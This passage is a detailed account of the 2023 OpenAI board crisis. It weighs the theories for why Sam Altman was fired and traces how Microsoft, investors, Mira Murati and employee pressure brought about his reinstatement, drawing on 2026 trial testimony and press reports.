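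Gwern inferred that Sutskever learned from this discussion why Altman really wanted Toner gone. Altman had told the directors that her paper was the problem, but his actual aim was to end the company's ties to effective altruism. In Gwern's account, Sutskever now had written proof that Altman had misled the board, and he changed sides that day. The theory would explain the timing of the firing. It would also explain the directors' silence, since their best evidence was a private conversation among executives who might sue.

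The first difficulty came from a report in Time. Two people familiar with the discussions said the Toner episode did not spur the decision to fire Altman, but was one of several incidents that had convinced the four directors they could not trust him. Gwern replied that Time had not said what did spur the decision, and still believed the Slack discussion was probably the final trigger. The reply was fair then, because Time's sources were close to the board and had an interest in making the decision look considered.

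Sutskever's testimony is much harder to reconcile with the theory. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, and he compiled the Sutskever memo after several discussions with the independent directors. He could hardly have done all that between a Slack conversation on 15 November and the vote on the 16th. The Times also reported a more personal grievance. When Altman promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level in October, Sutskever told several directors that he might quit, and they took this as a demand to choose between him and Altman. His lawyer said it was "categorically false" that he had threatened to quit.

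The quoted messages also do not fully support Gwern's reading of them. An executive who wants more distance from effective altruism is not necessarily proposing to remove a director, and the quoted passage does not show that Altman wrote the message or agreed with it. Gwern acknowledged that the wider conversation was missing. The discussion may have made the four directors feel that they had to hurry, but it did not turn Sutskever against Altman. Gwern was more accurate in guessing, from the same scattered reports, that Murati might have been one of the executives who complained to the board.

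### How far safety mattered

Days after the firing, Reuters reported that some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q* could be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence, which encouraged speculation that the directors had seen something alarming. Toner denied in 2024 that a technical advance had frightened them, according to Hetzner, and the complaints made public since then concern Altman's conduct. Gwern also dismissed Q*, arguing that it explained nothing unless something connected with it had happened on the day of the Slack discussion, but that argument depends on the Slack theory being right.

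Toner has rejected the broader safety explanation since the month of the firing. After stepping down, she wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI’s work" and that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company. She had a reason to say this, since the public was more likely to forgive directors who had caught a dishonest executive than directors who had panicked about AI. But WilmerHale, which worked for the board that took Altman back, also ruled out product safety as the reason, and agreement between opposing sides makes her account more credible. Murati, whose complaints supplied much of the case against Altman, testified that her issue with him was not safety but "Sam creating chaos", as Slashdot quotes her.

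Yet some of the complaints concerned safety procedures. Murati could object to what Altman had told her about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review even if she thought the model was harmless. The directors could also see, without believing that GPT-4 was dangerous, that they could not rely on his word about what the deployment safety board had approved.

Safety therefore mattered mainly because of the directors' job. Apart from Sutskever, they were part-time outsiders who depended on the chief executive to tell them whether the company was following its own rules. In Mowshowitz's account, the directors wanted a more cautious OpenAI, and they acted because Altman's campaign against Toner threatened their power to insist on one. Some of Mowshowitz's readers asked why the directors had not simply filled the empty seats with allies. He answered that Altman would then have stayed in charge after the board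 had openly declared that it did not trust him.

An ordinary board might also have fired a chief executive who hid his ownership of a company fund, but it would have had more reason to keep him while the business was doing well. OpenAI's directors were supposed to put the mission ahead of the business, and they expected to rely on Altman's word about systems far more powerful than GPT-4.

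## How Altman returned: Microsoft, investors, employees and the negotiations

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion when they fired Altman, yet they agreed to reinstate him within five days. In an early 2024 podcast interview that Musk's lawyers later played in court, Altman said the board could legally fire him but "in practice, it didn't quite work", and he called this "its own kind of governance failure", according to The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026). The directors could not control whether the staff stayed, whether Microsoft would hire them, or whether the new chief executive would defend the firing.

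### The directors' plan

The directors expected OpenAI to carry on without Altman, according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on more than 300 interviews and is summarised in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (中国企业家杂志, 2026). Murati already ran much of the daily work, and the directors thought the company's reputation would attract a strong permanent successor. They kept the plan secret and told Murati only on the evening of Thursday 16 November, by video call. She agreed to take over and said she was confident she could explain the change to the other executives and to Microsoft.

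Because of the secrecy, Murati had less than a day to prepare. She warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, only 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman he was fired, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents. Scott wrote that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck". At a staff meeting two hours after the announcement, Murati read out a question about whether a specific incident had led to the firing. Sutskever replied that he could not give details.

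By that night Brockman, Pachocki and a handful of other researchers had resigned. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would leave too. The plan had assumed that the staff would accept Murati, so it was in trouble before investors had much time to organise.

### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it had money, computers and rights to OpenAI's technology. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman to ask if he was free to talk. Altman was on a call with the board, less than a day after it had fired him. Nadella told him to call afterwards because he had "one idea". By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday.

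Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost about $25 billion. That averages more than $30 million for each of roughly 770 employees, although the shares were probably spread very unevenly.

Nadella said in his deposition that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them to competitors would have been worse. He told the jury, "We wanted to hang on to the band" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). On the Monday after the firing, he said publicly that he was "open to both options" (Chloe Taylor, 2023, *OpenAI’s new CEO once labeled himself ‘super opinionated’*). He was probably sincere, because Microsoft already had rights to much of what these people had built, and $25 billion was a lot to pay to keep them together.

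Nadella hoped he would never have to honour the offer, but it changed the negotiations. Without it, employees who quit in protest would have given up their unvested shares and taken jobs at different companies. The offer let them leave as a group and keep working under Altman, so the board had to take a threat of mass resignation seriously.

### Investors and the share sale

Bloomberg reported that Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was working with Microsoft to bring Altman back. The Information named two other investors, Tiger Global and Sequoia Capital. *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023) reported that the firing had shocked them. Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported that by Sunday afternoon the executives and investors seeking Altman's return had reached an impasse over the makeup and role of the board that would supervise him, and that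 a decision to restore him could come quickly.

Thrive also had influence over the staff. It was about to lead a share purchase that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would let employees sell some of their shares. The Information reported that the firing put the sale at risk, and later that it would go ahead after Altman's return. Employees who thought the board had behaved badly therefore also stood to lose a lot of money if the firing was not reversed. No public evidence separates their objections to the board from their financial interest, and many probably acted on both.

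### Murati changes sides

Over the weekend Murati planned to rehire Altman, whom she had replaced. The directors, or at least D'Angelo, knew about the plan, according to what she later told Altman. The best record of her actions is a set of 78 texts that she and Altman exchanged over 14 hours between Sunday evening and Monday morning. The texts became exhibits in Musk v. Altman, and *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes them in detail.

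While Murati was meeting the directors, Altman asked her whether things were going "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Directionally very bad." The directors would not let him join the meeting, and they wanted to install a new chief executive that night. Murati called their choice "rando twitch guy". Altman offered to walk away if that would help. Field places this exchange at around 2:30 on Monday morning, but Sunday evening in San Francisco seems more likely, because the board had not yet appointed Shear.

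Murati still wanted Altman back after the directors had explained their reasons to her, if not to the other executives. "They’ve walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you," she wrote to him in one reply, adding that they had also explained why he could not be chief executive. This complicates the usual account of the board's silence, because a fuller explanation on Friday might have persuaded other employees but would not necessarily have kept her on the board's side.

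Toner testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" after the firing and "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to it. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "she didn’t realize that she was the wind." In Toner's account, Murati would stay on as interim chief executive only if the board could make the decision legitimate, and did not see that its legitimacy depended largely on her support.

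Toner's criticism describes the directors' difficulty well but is somewhat unfair to Murati. The directors had given her one night's notice and a public statement with no examples, then expected her to win over staff who were already resigning. Her complaints about how Altman managed people did not commit her to defending his removal. The criticism is strongest on Murati's silence about her own part, because employees might have taken the accusations more seriously if they had known that their interim chief executive had supplied much of the evidence.

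Murati's conduct from Sunday onwards was active, not "passive". She told Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on" what seems to have been the board's second statement. After the board replaced her, hers was the first signature on the employee letter. On Monday morning she asked Nadella for a public show of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk.

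Murati defended her actions at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* that she said she had acted quickly once she realised the board's decision could be catastrophic, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise. Friday night's resignations support her claim. But by Monday the main danger to the company was a threat by nearly all its staff to leave, and she had helped make a collapse credible by being the first to sign that threat.

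### The search for another chief executive

After losing Murati, the directors had to find an outside chief executive over a weekend. Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub, and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI reportedly turned them down. During the same days, the directors held merger talks with Anthropic and discussed having its chief executive, Dario Amodei, run OpenAI. Toner testified that she had thought this "worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Lopatto, 2026).

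Amodei declined. Even if he had agreed, Microsoft could probably have stopped the merger. The directors could dismiss their chief executive without asking Microsoft, but a 2019 internal OpenAI memo described by GeekWire lists mergers among the "Major Decisions" that needed investors' approval. Microsoft then held 85% of the vote on such decisions. A Microsoft executive testified that Microsoft still had approval rights when OpenAI restructured in 2025.

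That left Emmett Shear, who accepted on Sunday. In a post that Fortune (2023) quoted, Shear denied that the board had fired Altman over a disagreement about safety, and wrote that he was "not crazy enough" to take the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. He intended to investigate the firing, and promised to spend his first month talking to employees, partners and investors and to press for governance changes if needed.

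The programme was sensible, but OpenAI could not wait a month. Dozens of employees announced they were resigning when they heard of Shear's appointment, and by Tuesday he was talking to the directors about a deal that would end his job. After 72 hours as chief executive, he said he was "deeply pleased" with the result, according to Fortune (2023).

### The employee letter

In their letter, employees demanded the reinstatement of Brockman as well as Altman and threatened to join both men at Microsoft. They wrote that the way the board had handled the firing "has jeopardized all of this work", and complained that it had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company". According to Columbia Journalism Review, they also attributed Toner's remark about the mission to the board as a whole.

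Counts of the employees who signed differ because signatures kept arriving. Axios gives 745 of 770 employees, about 97%. Field gives more than 750, and 凤凰网科技 gives more than 700 of about 770. By any of these counts, very few employees did not sign.

Why employees signed is harder to tell. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she had supported Altman's return only because she feared the company would otherwise collapse into Microsoft. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* quotes her as saying she understood his return to be "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate". According to Piedmont Exedra, she also worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the ones who had left.

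Campbell's reasoning shows how Microsoft's offer could win support for Altman even among people who disliked it. If the staff were going to move to Microsoft unless he was reinstated, an employee who wanted OpenAI to stay independent had to want him back. Each new signature made the move more likely, which gave the remaining employees more reason to sign. Some of them must also have realized that it would be awkward to be one of the few who had refused if Altman returned.

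Sutskever is the clearest case of someone who signed without trusting Altman. He testified that he had backtracked to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. He had told the other directors that Altman was a liar, and nothing he is known to have learned that weekend contradicted that, but he had found out that they might lose the company by firing Altman. He had a large shareholding to protect, but he had also helped found OpenAI.

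The board nearly collapsed after Sutskever changed sides. Early on Monday, Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign." Scott asked, "For real this time?" and she told him that Sutskever had signed "our petition". But Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were still three of the four remaining directors. Nobody outside the board could force them out, and Altman needed their agreement to return.

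### The terms of return

In a tense call after the firing, the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and he answered, "I can't change my personality," according to the New Yorker, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Altman's side wanted him cleared of wrongdoing, and Bloomberg reported that his return depended on the board doing so. The two sides settled on an investigation, which let them put off deciding who had been right.

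They also had to agree on new directors. On Tuesday 21 November, Altman discussed candidates by text with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. A later GeekWire article gives the names that were blacked out when the messages were first released. Scott's reaction to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, was "strong, strong no". Nadella objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and admitted in court that this was because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March.

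GeekWire calls this "closer to a shadow veto". Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, got a board seat even though Smith had called him "mercurial" and too risky, which partly supports Nadella's account. Altman was not enthusiastic about Summers either. He wrote "it’s bullshit but i want to save this" before asking whether the Microsoft executives could live with it.

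Microsoft did not get its way on every name, but Altman was asking the nonprofit's largest investor to approve the people who would oversee him while he negotiated his return. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough maturity to make sure OpenAI "doesn’t blow up." He had already called the old board's handling of the firing "amateur city".

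The departing directors gained more from that night's agreement than press accounts of their total defeat suggested. D'Angelo stayed on the board, alongside Summers and Bret Taylor. Altman and Brockman returned without board seats, so Altman had no vote on who supervised him. That lasted only until March 2024, when WilmerHale's review ended and the new directors restored him to the board.

### A revolt or a campaign

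While Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin were reporting, hundreds of OpenAI employees publicly posted hearts to support Altman, and many wrote that "OpenAI is nothing without its people." Reporters could see much less of what Altman himself was doing.

The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Altman flew back to his San Francisco home on the day of the firing and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He said he stopped for cocktails at six each evening and told people to relax, but according to his phone records, he spent more than twelve hours a day on calls. The magazine also reported that Chris Lehane, a communications consultant, and Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, helped him plan his return. Lehane urged him to use social media, and Chesky sent a journalist negative information about the board. Nobody has shown that the Journal received any of it, but reporters covering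 the crisis that week were working during a publicity campaign on Altman's behalf.

Altman has maintained that he was ready to accept the firing until others fought back. The New Yorker's account differs, as thezvi points out. Altman testified that he had been in a "fog of war" and was willing "to run back into a burning building". His offer to Murati to walk away slightly supports his version, although he made the offer halfway through a negotiation.

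McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Her account is secondhand, and she was one of the people they would have been accusing. Murati, whose name came first on the letter, testified that the staff, and not Microsoft, had organised it, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Trial*, an automated summary of trial coverage. Murati's texts are better evidence than either recollection, and they show that Altman discussed the letter's timing with her after his dismissal. He asked whether it was time to send it to the board, and she told him that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors did not care if everyone quit.

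The employees' anger was probably real. Researchers resigned on the first night, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, and the directors had given the staff no reason that might outweigh their loyalty to Altman. But the employees could have demanded an explanation, an outside inquiry or a different board. Altman, his advisers, Microsoft and the investors all wanted him reinstated, and by Monday they had made that the easiest demand for the staff to unite behind.
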